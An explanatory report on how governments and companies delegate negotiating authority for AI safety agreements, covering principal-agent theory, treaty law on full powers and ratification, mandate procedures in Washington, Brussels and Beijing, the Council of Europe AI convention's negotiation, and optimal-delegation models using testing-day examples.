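# Delegating negotiating authority in multilateral AI safety agreements

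## Who negotiates AI safety agreements, and for whom

In an AI safety agreement, governments, companies or both commit to one another on how they will build, test or release advanced AI models. The agreement might require outside testing before a model is released to the public, prompt reports of serious incidents, or a cap on the computing power used in training. The negotiators are mostly diplomats, officials, lawyers and executives, who usually represent a ministry, cabinet, board or group of countries that is not at the talks. How much they may promise, who sets those limits and whose approval they need afterwards all affect which agreements are possible.

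In political science and economics, the principal is the person or body on whose behalf a negotiator acts, and the agent is the negotiator. ("Agent" here does not mean an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks on its own.) Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back, so a principal must be able to both grant authority and revoke it. The US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but that power alone does not make it the president's principal. It becomes one when it authorises the president to write, say, environmental rules on its behalf and keeps the right to withdraw the permission. By the same test, a company that lobbies a government may greatly influence that government's negotiators without being their principal.

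A mandate is the authority and instructions that a principal gives its negotiator, or agent. In the US Department of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, and the secretary of commerce has made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before release. In this case, the secretary is the principal, CAISI is the agent, and the secretary's directives are part of the mandate. The new agreements built on older partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit those directives.

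### A bargain over testing days

Suppose two governments, or a government and a developer, are bargaining over how many days, from 0 to 100, a developer must test a new model before releasing it. (A developer is a company that builds frontier models, the most capable ones of their time.) The cautious side would rather have no agreement than accept fewer than 30 days, and the hurried side would rather have no agreement than accept more than 70. The range from 30 to 70 days is the zone of agreement, the set of terms that every party prefers to having no deal. They still disagree within this range, because the cautious side wants more days and the hurried side wants fewer.

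Suppose the cautious side sends an agent. It may give the agent a floor, a minimum position below which the agent may not agree. A floor of 30 days lets the agent sign any deal the principal would accept. A floor of 45 days rules out some deals that the principal would prefer to no deal, though the principal may have reasons to want that. The hurried side wants fewer days, so its "floor" is a maximum of 70 days.

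Discretion is the range of terms that a negotiator may accept without asking again. An agent told only to accept nothing below 45 has discretion over everything from 45 to 100, while an agent told to get exactly 60 has none. Hawkins and colleagues compare a military commander who tells a lieutenant to take a hill, leaving the tactics open, with one who orders a frontal assault at noon. They add that an agent usually has some further freedom that nobody meant to grant, because control is never perfect.

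A signed agreement often still needs ratification, which in the narrow sense is the domestic approval that makes a negotiated text binding. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, uses the word for any domestic decision, formal or informal, that a deal needs. This includes the US Senate's two-thirds vote on a treaty and labour unions' cooperation with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. If the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even if parliament approved the programme. By this definition, a company board that must release the money for 50 days of testing is also a ratifier.

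Putnam calls the set of all agreements that would win approval at home the win-set. The people at home vote on the text as it stands, because any amendment reopens the talks. If a single person decides for the cautious side, its win-set is 30 to 100 days, and the other side will accept no more than 70. If the cautious side's legislature must also approve, and would reject anything under 50, its win-set shrinks to 50 to 100, and the range that both sides could ratify shrinks from 30–70 to 50–70. An agent might then sign for 40 days in good faith, only for the legislature to reject the agreement. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, a promise broken by someone who could not deliver it, and the other side may find it hard to tell from ordinary cheating. If the legislature insists on at least 80 days, there is no overlap, and negotiating skill cannot create one. Something like this happened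 before the Falklands war of 1982, when London or Buenos Aires rejected one tentative agreement after another for domestic reasons.

### Why principals delegate, and what they risk

Some reasons for sending an agent apply to any negotiation. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard advises business people to use one when they do not know the subject, when time or distance keeps them from the talks, or when they get on badly with the other side. Expertise is especially important in AI, because few ministers could judge for themselves whether 40 days is enough to find a dangerous capability in a new model.

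A group of states also cannot negotiate well if every member talks at once. In *Non-exclusive delegation to the European External Action Service*, a study of the European Union's diplomatic service, Dijkstra (2017) makes the usual argument that a common representative gives small countries more weight and saves them the cost of separate diplomatic networks. Dijkstra adds that a military commander under time pressure is better off with instructions from one office than from 28 ambassadors with opposing views. States also delegate because they distrust one another, which is why the EU's members leave the interpretation of their common laws to a court.

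Some negotiations also depend on secrecy. Putnam recalls that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted their arms-for-hostages deal of the 1980s, but that the talks collapsed once the public learned of them. The secrets in AI testing are more technical. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the work takes place in classified settings, so only a few people can know the details and outsiders cannot check what their representatives have agreed. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it the following month.

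A principal may also choose a negotiator, or limit that negotiator's authority, to change what the other side will offer. Economists call this strategic delegation, and it works even when the principal has the time and knowledge to negotiate directly.

The risk of delegating is that the agent may do something the principal does not want. Hawkins and colleagues divide such behaviour into shirking, where the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, where the agent moves the outcome toward its own preferences. The agent's incentive for slippage is measured by its bias, which is the difference between the terms it would choose and those the principal would choose with the same knowledge. If a fully informed principal would settle for 60 days and the agent for 45, the bias is 15 days.

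Bias would do little harm if the principal could see everything, but the agent usually knows more. Suppose the hurried side hints over dinner that it could accept 65 days, but the agent signs for 45 and reports that nothing better was on offer. The principal was not at the dinner, so it doesn't know about the hint. It can demand reports or send an observer, but supervision takes money and time, which Hawkins and colleagues count as losses from delegation even when the agent is entirely loyal.

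Some evidence on how agents affect negotiations comes from property sales. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* compared sales with and without intermediaries. Prices were higher with an agent than when buyer and seller dealt directly, but more negotiations ended in impasse. Sellers therefore have to weigh the higher price against the greater chance of no sale. A house sale has two parties and one main number to settle, so we can infer little from the sizes of these effects about a safety agreement among a dozen governments. Still, using agents could lead to better terms but fewer deals there too.

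### Who signs, and what the signature does

Existing and proposed arrangements differ first in who signs them. Some are between states, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI. Others could be between developers. The clearest example is still a proposal, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's "coordinated pausing" scheme, in which tests for dangerous capabilities determine whether developers may continue. The scheme is related to the pacing agreement, in which developers commit to slowing the growth of model capabilities while safety work catches up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) includes coordinated pausing in its review.

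Public bodies and developers jointly sign a third group of agreements. This group includes CAISI's testing agreements and the Paris Call of November 2026, a French-led declaration. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The White House Accord of September 2026 is harder to place because Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe six companies as its signatories, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump also signed.

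What a signature commits anyone to is a separate matter. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, drew up guidelines on this for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, a legal body of the Organization of American States. They distinguish three forms:

- A treaty is a written agreement, usually between states, that binds them under international law. Its title does not matter, and neither does the procedure by which each state approves it at home.
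- A contract also binds, but under national law or some other body of law outside the international system. A clause naming the governing law is the best sign of one.
- A political commitment binds nobody legally. Its force is purely political or moral.

An agreement's wording can suggest whether it is a treaty. "The parties shall test each model for 50 days" reads like a treaty, while "the participants intend to test each model for 50 days" reads like a political commitment. But Hollis warns that no particular words settle the question and that states use different criteria. Some look at what the signatories intended, and others at the text, subject and context regardless of intent, so two governments can sign the same document and disagree about whether it is a treaty. The law is unsettled enough that a United Nations special rapporteur has been drafting conclusions on how to tell treaties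 from non-binding agreements.

The form of an agreement matters to a negotiator because authority to make one kind of promise may not extend to another. Some states let a ministry conclude treaties in its own field, while others deny that a ministry can conclude treaties at all. Hollis therefore advises governments to confirm that another state's ministry has authority to make a treaty before concluding one with it. The form of agreements between agencies and companies can be just as unclear. For example, CAISI's announcement does not specify whether its agreements with the three developers are contracts.

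Scholefield and colleagues note that many of the international efforts on AI so far rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Governments can keep such promises even without formal safeguards. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Germany promised extra public spending, Japan promised to try for faster growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. The deal had no staged steps or conditions to protect anyone from a partner who backed out, and Germany and Japan acted more than six months before the American president did. Yet the governments carried out virtually every pledge, which Putnam attributes to the political and diplomatic damage that reneging would have caused. Bonn was an unusually successful summit, so it doesn't show that most political commitments hold.

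### Where a single decision-maker may be missing

The testing example gives each side one principal with one clear limit. Real sides often lack this.

Within a government, "central decision-makers" disagree on nearly every important issue, and Putnam suggests treating the state as a plural, as in "the state, they". Before the Bonn summit, officials in the German chancellor's office and economics ministry privately wanted the extra spending that foreigners were demanding, while the finance ministry and the central bank's leaders opposed it. Germany had no agreed position for a negotiator to represent, and the summit helped one faction win the dispute. A negotiator on AI safety would face the same problem if the security ministry wanted 60 days of testing and the commerce ministry would accept 20. In the talks between the United States and China on AI, both governments are divided in this way.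 Companies can be divided too, since the chief executive, the board and the people who run the safety tests may each want a different testing period.

Several governments that share one negotiator form a collective principal, and they must agree among themselves before they can instruct anyone. If three of them have minimums of 20, 30 and 50 days, an agent who signs for 40 satisfies the first two but not the third. Members can also keep speaking for themselves. At the 1995 Dayton peace conference on the former Yugoslavia, the EU's member states had appointed Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, as their representative and a co-chairman. France, Britain and Germany also took part in the talks, and French and British diplomats privately told the Americans that Bildt could not speak for them on certain issues. Dijkstra quotes the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke, who was left asking,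 "Whom did Bildt speak for?"

The last gap is between governments and the companies whose models are at issue. A government can promise another government 50 days of testing, but developers have the models, the engineers and most of the knowledge of what the tests would involve. A developer can promise to test its own models, but it cannot commit its competitors or a state. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, concedes that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Unlike disagreeing members of one side, governments and developers have separate principals, and neither principal can instruct the other's negotiator. A government that wants to offer testing days abroad may first have to bargain for them with developers at home.

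## How a government authorises its negotiators

Before a government can offer another government 50 days of testing, someone at home has to decide who may make the offer and within what limits. For a treaty, these decisions usually follow a set order.

A negotiator first needs permission to open talks, which may come from a foreign ministry, a cabinet or, in the EU, a council of ministers. Written instructions then set out what the negotiator should seek and avoid. The negotiator may also need to show the other side full powers, a document in which a state names the person who may negotiate a treaty, settle its text or consent to it on the state's behalf. Full powers need not repeat the instructions. For example, if the instructions forbid the negotiator to accept any period under 45 days, the full powers may omit that limit.

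When the talks end, the negotiators often initial the text, which usually just fixes the wording. Signature comes later. Signing some treaties binds the state at once, but under others the state signs subject to ratification and is not bound until it formally tells the other parties that it consents, normally after getting any domestic approval it needs. In the meantime, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A negotiator who is still waiting for a final answer from the government can also sign "ad referendum", which becomes a full signature only once the government confirms it.

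### Whose signature counts

A state cannot see the instructions given to another state's negotiator, so it needs a rule for whose authority to accept. Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lists people who represent their state without having to produce full powers. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do everything involved in concluding a treaty. Ambassadors can adopt the text of a treaty with their host country, which means agreeing on its final wording, and delegates to an international conference can adopt a text there. Neither position alone allows its holder to bind the state. Technology ministers, commerce secretaries and directors of AI testing institutes are not on the list, so they normally need full powers to sign a treaty, unless the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that those states intended to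 do without them.

Article 8 covers people who act without authority. If a technical adviser without full powers signs a treaty that promises 40 days of testing, the signature has no legal effect unless the adviser's government later confirms it. That government can therefore wait to decide whether it likes the deal, while the other side has nothing to rely on. The other side can protect itself by asking for full powers at the start.

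Article 47 covers negotiators who have authority but exceed a private limit on it. Suppose a minister has full powers and a secret instruction to accept no less than 45 days, but signs a binding treaty for 40. The government cannot use the broken instruction to escape the treaty unless it had told the other negotiating states about the limit before the minister gave consent. Without this rule, any government that regretted a treaty could produce a secret instruction and claim that its negotiator had ignored it.

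A principal could announce its floor to everyone, but the other side would then know the least the principal would accept. Requiring ratification is usually easier. Article 47 applies only when a negotiator expresses the state's consent to be bound, so if the minister's signature is subject to ratification, the government can decline to ratify at 40 days without a legal excuse.

A state that broke its own treaty-making rules when it consented to a treaty is usually still bound by it. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the state invoke the breach to invalidate its consent only if the breach was manifest and concerned an internal rule of fundamental importance. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its provisions as customary law.

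### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

In the United States, officials ask for authority through the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. The U.S. Department of State's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) incorporates the circular's substance into the department's manual. *Procedure for making and ratifying international agreements* distinguishes two types of request. One is for a full power to sign a treaty that the president will send to the Senate. The other is an action memorandum, in which a State Department office asks for authority to negotiate an agreement, conclude it, or both. The department can therefore authorise talks without yet committing to accept the result. For a treaty that will go to the Senate, the secretary of state may issue the full power or ask the president to do so. The *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2006) allows this after talks have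 started.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires every agency to consult the secretary of state before concluding an international agreement, even one it signs in its own name. An agency negotiating on the secretary's authority needs the secretary's approval. If the agency has separate authority to negotiate, the secretary only gives an opinion, which is a weaker check.

These rules would apply to CAISI, the AI testing centre, through its parent department. The U.S. Department of Commerce tells its units not to start negotiating an international agreement, wherever possible, until its general counsel has confirmed either that the secretary of state has authorised the talks or that the document is not an international agreement that needs such approval. If CAISI wanted to promise a foreign institute 50 days of joint testing, the department's lawyers would ideally classify the promise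 before anyone negotiated the number of days. The State Department can refuse or narrow a mandate, and so can the president, to whom it answers. The Senate votes on a treaty after it is signed.

The EU divides the same powers between institutions. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, normally recommends opening talks. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments meet, decides whether to authorise them. It may give the negotiator written directives and appoint a special committee that the negotiator must consult. The Council also decides on signature and later on "conclusion", the step that commits the EU. For many agreements, the European Parliament must consent before conclusion. The Council can therefore refuse or narrow the mandate at the start, while the Parliament has no vote on the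 mandate, only a right to information. The Commission has some power too, because the Council normally waits for its recommendation.

In China, the State Council, the central government's cabinet, grants the authority. Under a 1990 law on concluding treaties, the foreign ministry proposes talks, either alone or jointly with another ministry. Whoever proposes a treaty in the country's name also prepares a Chinese draft, which the State Council examines and decides on. If the talks require major changes to the draft, the revised version must go back to the State Council. A ministry has more freedom over an agreement in its own name and within its own field, but it must go to the State Council if the matter is of major importance or falls within another ministry's field. The premier or the foreign minister signs the full powers. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's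 permanent body, decides on ratification for treaties and important agreements that require it. Implementing rules in force since January 2023 add detail on how ministries submit their requests.

China's State Council can refuse a mandate or narrow it by changing the draft, and the foreign ministry can object earlier. A Chinese negotiator on a major treaty starts from a text that the State Council has already approved. In the EU's AI talks, by contrast, the member governments were drafting a list of aims.

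### A mandate for the first AI treaty

Those talks took place at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries. It is separate from the EU, though every EU member belongs to it. In 2021 the Council set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and in June 2022 its ministers told the committee to move quickly on a binding convention. The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan took part as observers.

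The EU was meanwhile negotiating its own AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021 and which covered much of the same subject matter as the convention. On 18 August 2022 the Commission asked for a mandate to negotiate the convention on the EU's behalf. The Council granted it on 21 November in *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022).

The mandate was narrower than the Commission wanted. It covered only matters within the EU's exclusive competence, meaning those on which only the EU can make a treaty. The Commission had to follow the Council's directives, which the Council could revise during the talks. It also had to consult a working party on telecommunications as its special committee. Member states could still take part in the talks, but they were to support the Commission.

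In a statement that the Council circulated with *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission objected to the restriction of its mandate to matters of exclusive EU competence. It called the restriction "legally incorrect" and wanted authority over everything within the EU's competences, exclusive or not, in case other matters came up during the talks. It also argued that the Council could revise the directives only on the Commission's initiative. But it thought the whole convention might fall within exclusive competence because the text overlapped so much with the AI Act, in which case the restriction would have little effect. The Commission accepted the mandate and reserved its rights.

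The member governments had worked on the directives through the autumn. In October 2022 the Czech presidency of the Council circulated a compromise text, *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Under that draft, the EU should aim for a convention that:

- was fully consistent with the proposed AI Act, taking account of later changes to the Act
- laid down rules for both public and private entities, in proportion to the risk
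- included a "disconnection clause", which would let EU members keep applying EU law among themselves
- allowed the EU itself to become a party

Almost every item in the negotiators' instructions set out what the EU "should aim to achieve". A negotiator told to aim for rules on private companies can accept weak ones and still have followed instructions, whereas a negotiator given a minimum would have to refuse anything below it. The Council could still reject a weak agreement later, since it would decide separately on signature and conclusion.

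The draft also contained two options on national security. Option B would have told the Commission to keep the subject out of the convention, because the AI Act excluded it. Option A instead stated that national security was each member state's sole responsibility. The Council's final decision includes Option A's statement, but the convention still excluded national security activities from its scope.

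### Did the mandate delay the talks?

The EU's need for a negotiating mandate delayed at least one session. In September 2022 the Commission unexpectedly told the committee that it needed more time to align the convention with the AI Act. According to *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), an essay by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, this effectively stopped EU member states from negotiating individually until the Commission had its mandate, and the committee moved its November meeting into 2023. The talks resumed on 1 February, about ten weeks after the Council's decision. With the Commission now representing the EU, the committee expected to finish by November 2023 (European Commission, *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed*, 2023).

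The committee did not finish by then. By June 2023 it had cancelled its September session and expected to adopt a text the following March or April. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) linked the new timetable to the AI Act, which the EU hoped to settle by the end of 2023. This second delay probably had less to do with getting a mandate than with what the EU wanted from the talks. If the final directives kept the draft's wording on consistency, the Commission was trying to make the treaty consistent with an act that EU legislators were still changing, so it had good reason to wait. The delay may also have mattered less than it seems, because in January 2024 the governments were still deadlocked over private companies and could hardly have finished much sooner.

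### The dispute over private companies

From the start, the United States had wanted the convention to cover only public bodies. Euractiv reported that Britain, Canada and Israel supported this position and the EU opposed it. In spring 2023 the Americans proposed an opt-in, under which the convention would apply to a government's own use of AI, and to companies only if that government declared that it would extend the rules to them. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that the European Commission proposed an opt-out instead. Under that plan, the convention would cover companies unless their government declared otherwise.

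Neither side gave way at the January 2024 session. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the United States and its allies threatened not to sign if the treaty's obligations extended beyond public bodies.

Article 3 of the final text differs somewhat from both plans. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' AI activities, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

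*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, shows that three parties had made declarations by October 2026 on how they will apply the treaty. Norway will apply its principles and obligations directly, the EU will apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories, including the United States, can wait until they ratify. Letting parties choose how to apply the treaty was a compromise that allowed the United States to sign, but it also means that governments with the same treaty obligation may ask very different things of their AI developers.

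### From initials to ratification

The negotiators initialled the convention on 17 May 2024, and the Council of Europe's ministers adopted it the same day. The EU's old argument about competence then resumed. MLex's *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* describes a clash between the Commission and member governments over who was entitled to sign.

*Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) accepts the Commission's view that the EU has exclusive competence to sign and that only the EU, not its members, should become a party. In return, the EU is to seek 27 votes, one for each member state, in the body that will oversee the convention. If it fails to get them, the Commission should propose letting the members join alongside the EU.

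The EU, the United States, Britain and seven other states signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024. The EU's signature was subject to conclusion, so it did not yet bind the EU. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of the EU adopted *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) on 21 April, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Ratification came three years and nine months after the Commission requested a negotiating mandate.

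On 23 October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified. The convention was not in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Its 27 members can't supply the three while only the EU is joining, so they must come from the other 19 of the Council's 46 members. Fifteen of those 19 have signed, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

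### When the text is only a political declaration

Governments can avoid most of this by choosing a political declaration, such as the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Vienna Convention applies only to treaties, so an official can sign a declaration without full powers, and Articles 8 and 47 don't apply. A minister who accepts 40 days despite a secret minimum of 45 creates no legal duty for the government. A declaration is faster, but other signatories can't infer from a signature that a cabinet or legislature supports it. A government may still require its officials to get permission before signing.

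The U.S. Congress changed the reporting rules for international agreements and some non-binding texts in its defence authorisation act for 2023, and the U.S. Department of State (2023) issued regulations to carry out the change. The secretary of state must now send Congress the text of "qualifying non-binding instruments" as well as international agreements, and must identify the legal authority for each (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This lets Congress find out what officials have promised, but officials do not need its permission to make those promises.

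## Choosing between a fixed minimum and room to bargain

After choosing a negotiator, a principal has to decide how much to leave to the negotiator's judgement. A tight mandate stops negotiators from giving too much away, but it also limits how far they can act on what they learn in the talks. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, and in simple cases they can calculate the best mandate exactly.

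### Five forms of mandate

In the bargain over testing days, the cautious side would rather have no agreement than accept fewer than 30 days. It could give its negotiator any of five kinds of mandate, listed here from tightest to loosest:

| Form | Example | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | "Sign for exactly 60 days" | The principal knows what it will get | The talks fail if the other side would accept only 55 |
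| Floor | "Accept nothing under 30" | No deal is worse than having none | The negotiator may settle for 30 when 60 was available |
| Floor with a target | "Aim for 60 and accept nothing under 30" | The principal can also judge the result against the target | The target may be wrong by the time the talks end |
| Conditional instructions | "Accept nothing under 30, or under 60 if new models fail a safety test" | The minimum follows the facts | Someone has to run the test, and it may give the wrong answer |
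| Objectives only | "Get enough testing to find dangerous capabilities" | The negotiator can use everything they learn | The principal can hardly tell whether the negotiator did badly |

Before major treaty talks, China's State Council approves a draft that is close to a fixed text. The EU's draft directives for the Council of Europe's AI convention consisted mostly of objectives. A mandate can also combine several forms, for example by fixing the wording on national security but setting only a minimum number of testing days.

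A loose mandate can make a negotiator demand more. *Negotiating Through an Agent* analyses negotiators who need their principal's approval afterwards but do not know the least the principal would accept. The less sure they are of that minimum, the more they demand, and cautious negotiators demand more still. A negotiator who has only objectives and fears rejection at home might therefore insist on 45 days and lose a deal at 40 that the principal would have welcomed. Telling the negotiator that the minimum is 30 would prevent this.

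### When a floor beats a fixed position

The economist Bengt Holmström first analysed this kind of choice in 1977. In his model, the principal does not know the right decision, and the negotiator will learn it but is biased. The principal cannot pay the negotiator more for a better result, so it can only limit which decisions the negotiator may make.

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) summarises the simplest version of Holmström's model, in which the negotiator wants too high a number and the best limit is therefore a cap. The best limit in the testing example is a floor, because the negotiator there wants too low a number.

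Suppose the right testing period is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 days. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so an agreement that is 20 days out costs 400 and one that is 40 days out costs 1,600. The negotiator will learn the right number during the talks but would settle 20 days short of it. The principal has three main options:

- **Full discretion.** The agreement is always 20 days short, so the loss is 400.
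- **A fixed number.** The best guess is 50 days. The average squared error is 100²/12, or about 833.
- **A floor of 20 days.** If the right number is above 40, which happens 60% of the time, the negotiator signs for 20 days too few and the loss is 400. If it is below 40, the negotiator would like to go under 20, but the floor prevents it. The right number is then somewhere between 0 and 40, and the average squared error from signing for 20 is 40²/12, or about 133. The overall average is 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 133, or about 293.

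No other floor does better than 20. Call the floor *f* and the bias *b*. The floor matters only when the right number is below *f* + *b*, because above that the negotiator already wants more than *f*. When the floor matters, the right number averages (*f* + *b*)/2. The principal should raise the floor until it equals that average, which happens when *f* = *b*.

Calculus gives the same answer. The average loss from a floor is

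L(*f*) = [(*f*³ + *b*³)/3 + *b*²(100 − *f* − *b*)] / 100.

Its slope is (*f*² − *b*²)/100, which is zero when *f* = *b*. The loss from the best floor is then *b*² − *b*³/75.

| Bias and best floor (days) | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a fixed 50 | Loss with the best floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 833 | 87 |
| 20 | 400 | 833 | 293 |
| 30 | 900 | 833 | 540 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 833 | 747 |
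| 50 | 2,500 | 833 | 833 |

The floor beats the fixed number until the bias reaches 50 days. A negotiator with that much bias never wants more than 50 days, so a floor of 50 has the same effect as an order to sign for 50. With any larger bias, the principal should simply fix the number. (The full-discretion column follows the standard model in letting the negotiator agree to any number, even a negative one. If nobody can agree to less than zero, full discretion with a bias of 20 loses 347 instead of 400, which is still more than 293.)

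In this model, the negotiator picks a number, and there is no counterpart who can refuse it or make a better offer after hearing about the floor. The model therefore shows how a principal should guard against its own negotiator, but not how to use a floor as leverage over the counterpart.

### When a single floor is the wrong limit

A floor is a range with a lower limit and no upper limit. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single range is the best mandate when the negotiator's preferences are close enough to the principal's. But Melumad and Shibano (1991) found that a single range can be a poor choice if the negotiator's preferences barely respond to the facts.

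Suppose a negotiator always wants a number near 50 days, rising evenly from 40 when the right number is 0 to 60 when it is 100. Full discretion produces a loss of 533, and a floor or cap would only make this negotiator less responsive. The principal does better by allowing only two numbers, 25 and 75. The negotiator will then pick 75 when the right number is above 50 and 25 when it is below, which reduces the loss to 208.

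Banning compromises can also help when there are only a few possible right answers. Suppose the right number of days must be 10, 50 or 90, and the negotiator wants to settle 15 days short. If the floor allows it, they will sign for 35 when the right number is 50, and for 75 when it is 90. If the principal permits only 10, 50 and 90, the negotiator will choose the right number every time, because it is closer to what they want than the next number down. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to judges' instructions to juries, which forbid a jury that suspects murder from compromising on manslaughter if the evidence rules manslaughter out.

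Agreements usually cover several issues. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that with two issues, it can be best for the principal to fix the sum of the two numbers and leave the difference to the negotiator. Suppose the parties must agree on days of testing for cyberattack skills and days for biological weapons knowledge. The right number for each could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the negotiator wants too few of both by the same amount. Fixing each at 50 gives a total loss of 1,667. Requiring 100 days altogether and letting the negotiator divide them halves the loss to 833, however large the bias. The negotiator can't reduce the total and has no reason to favour one kind of test over the other, so the division reflects what the negotiator knows. If the negotiator cared more about avoiding one kind of test, the division would reflect that preference too.

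The calculations so far also assume that the principal knows how likely each option is to be the right one. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies principals who don't know this and finds that the best rule can be partly random. In one version, the negotiator can always choose a default action, or can choose from a range whose limits are set at random. A cabinet is unlikely to set negotiating limits this way, but the result shows that the case for a simple floor depends on assumptions about the odds.

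### Limits in trade agreements

Trade policy offers the best-studied real examples. Members of the World Trade Organization promise to keep each tariff below a cap rather than at an exact level. *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) treats this as a delegation problem in which governments write the agreement together and each later learns how much pressure it will face from its own industries. Under fairly broad conditions, a cap is the best rule they can write.

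Many governments charge lower tariffs than their caps allow. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the caps. A limit in an agreement therefore need not become the norm. Likewise, if a treaty required at least 30 days of testing, some governments could still demand 60.

Bagwell and Amador later studied a case closer to a negotiator's mandate in *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (2019), with the US Congress as the principal and the president as the agent. They assume that the president, who answers to the whole country, wants lower tariffs than Congress does. Congress put a floor under American tariffs by limiting the cuts the president could negotiate to 50% of existing tariffs in 1934, 15% for most goods in 1955, 50% in 1962 and 60% in 1974.

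In Bagwell and Amador's model, the president learns during the talks how much the other country's promises are worth. A government that cuts its tariffs can still keep imports out with quotas or licences, as a US senator complained in 1949. A president who finds such loopholes should offer smaller tariff cuts, leaving tariffs above the floor. An AI negotiator might similarly learn that the other side's 50 days of testing would give evaluators very little access to the model.

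Bagwell and Amador find that a floor is optimal under certain conditions and that the American laws broadly fit the theory. That fit doesn't prove that Congress chose its limits for this reason, and other economists have argued that Congress wanted to escape its own vote-trading over tariffs. The model also leaves out any effect of the floor on what the foreign government offers.

### When the counterpart has private information

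*Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) adds a counterpart with information that neither the principal nor the negotiator has. Suppose a government lets its AI testing agency offer developers free use of government computers in return for longer testing. The agency knows how useful the extra testing would be, and each developer knows how much the delay would cost it. The cabinet cannot join the talks, but it can decide in advance which offers the agency may make.

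The agency offers a menu, such as 20 days of testing in exchange for one unit of computing time, or 60 days for five. The developer picks one option or walks away. A developer that can tolerate a delay will choose 60 days, and one in a hurry will choose 20, so the menu sorts developers without anyone asking about their costs.

Thereze and Vaidya compare this with an ideal arrangement in which the principal hears from both sides and decides the outcome itself. They prove that the principal can get a given result through a negotiator if and only if it meets two conditions:

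- The negotiator is willing to take part and to act on what they really know, given what they expect the counterpart to do on average.
- The counterpart is willing to take part and to choose honestly even after learning everything the negotiator knows.

The second condition is stricter because a menu reveals information. If the agency offers a lot of computing time for 60 days, the developer can infer that the agency badly wants the 60 days. The disadvantage of using a negotiator is whatever the principal loses by having to meet this stricter condition.

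The theorem leads to a practical rule for a negotiator who is too willing to spend the principal's resources, such as an agency in the testing example that cares about testing but not about the other uses of government computers. The cabinet should let the agency offer the menus it likes best, up to a ceiling on expected spending. If the agency wants to go above the ceiling, it must offer the most generous menu allowed. The rule holds if the amount by which the agency overvalues testing does not shrink as testing becomes more useful, and if the odds of different benefit levels follow a common statistical pattern.

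The ceiling applies to the menu as a whole. A flat ban on deals above 50 days might rule out menus the cabinet would want, because a long option for developers that lose little from delay may be a good trade. A simpler rule works under further assumptions, including that developers that lose a lot from delay are more common than those that lose little. The cabinet sets the most computing time it will give for each number of days, and the agency can offer any combination within those limits.

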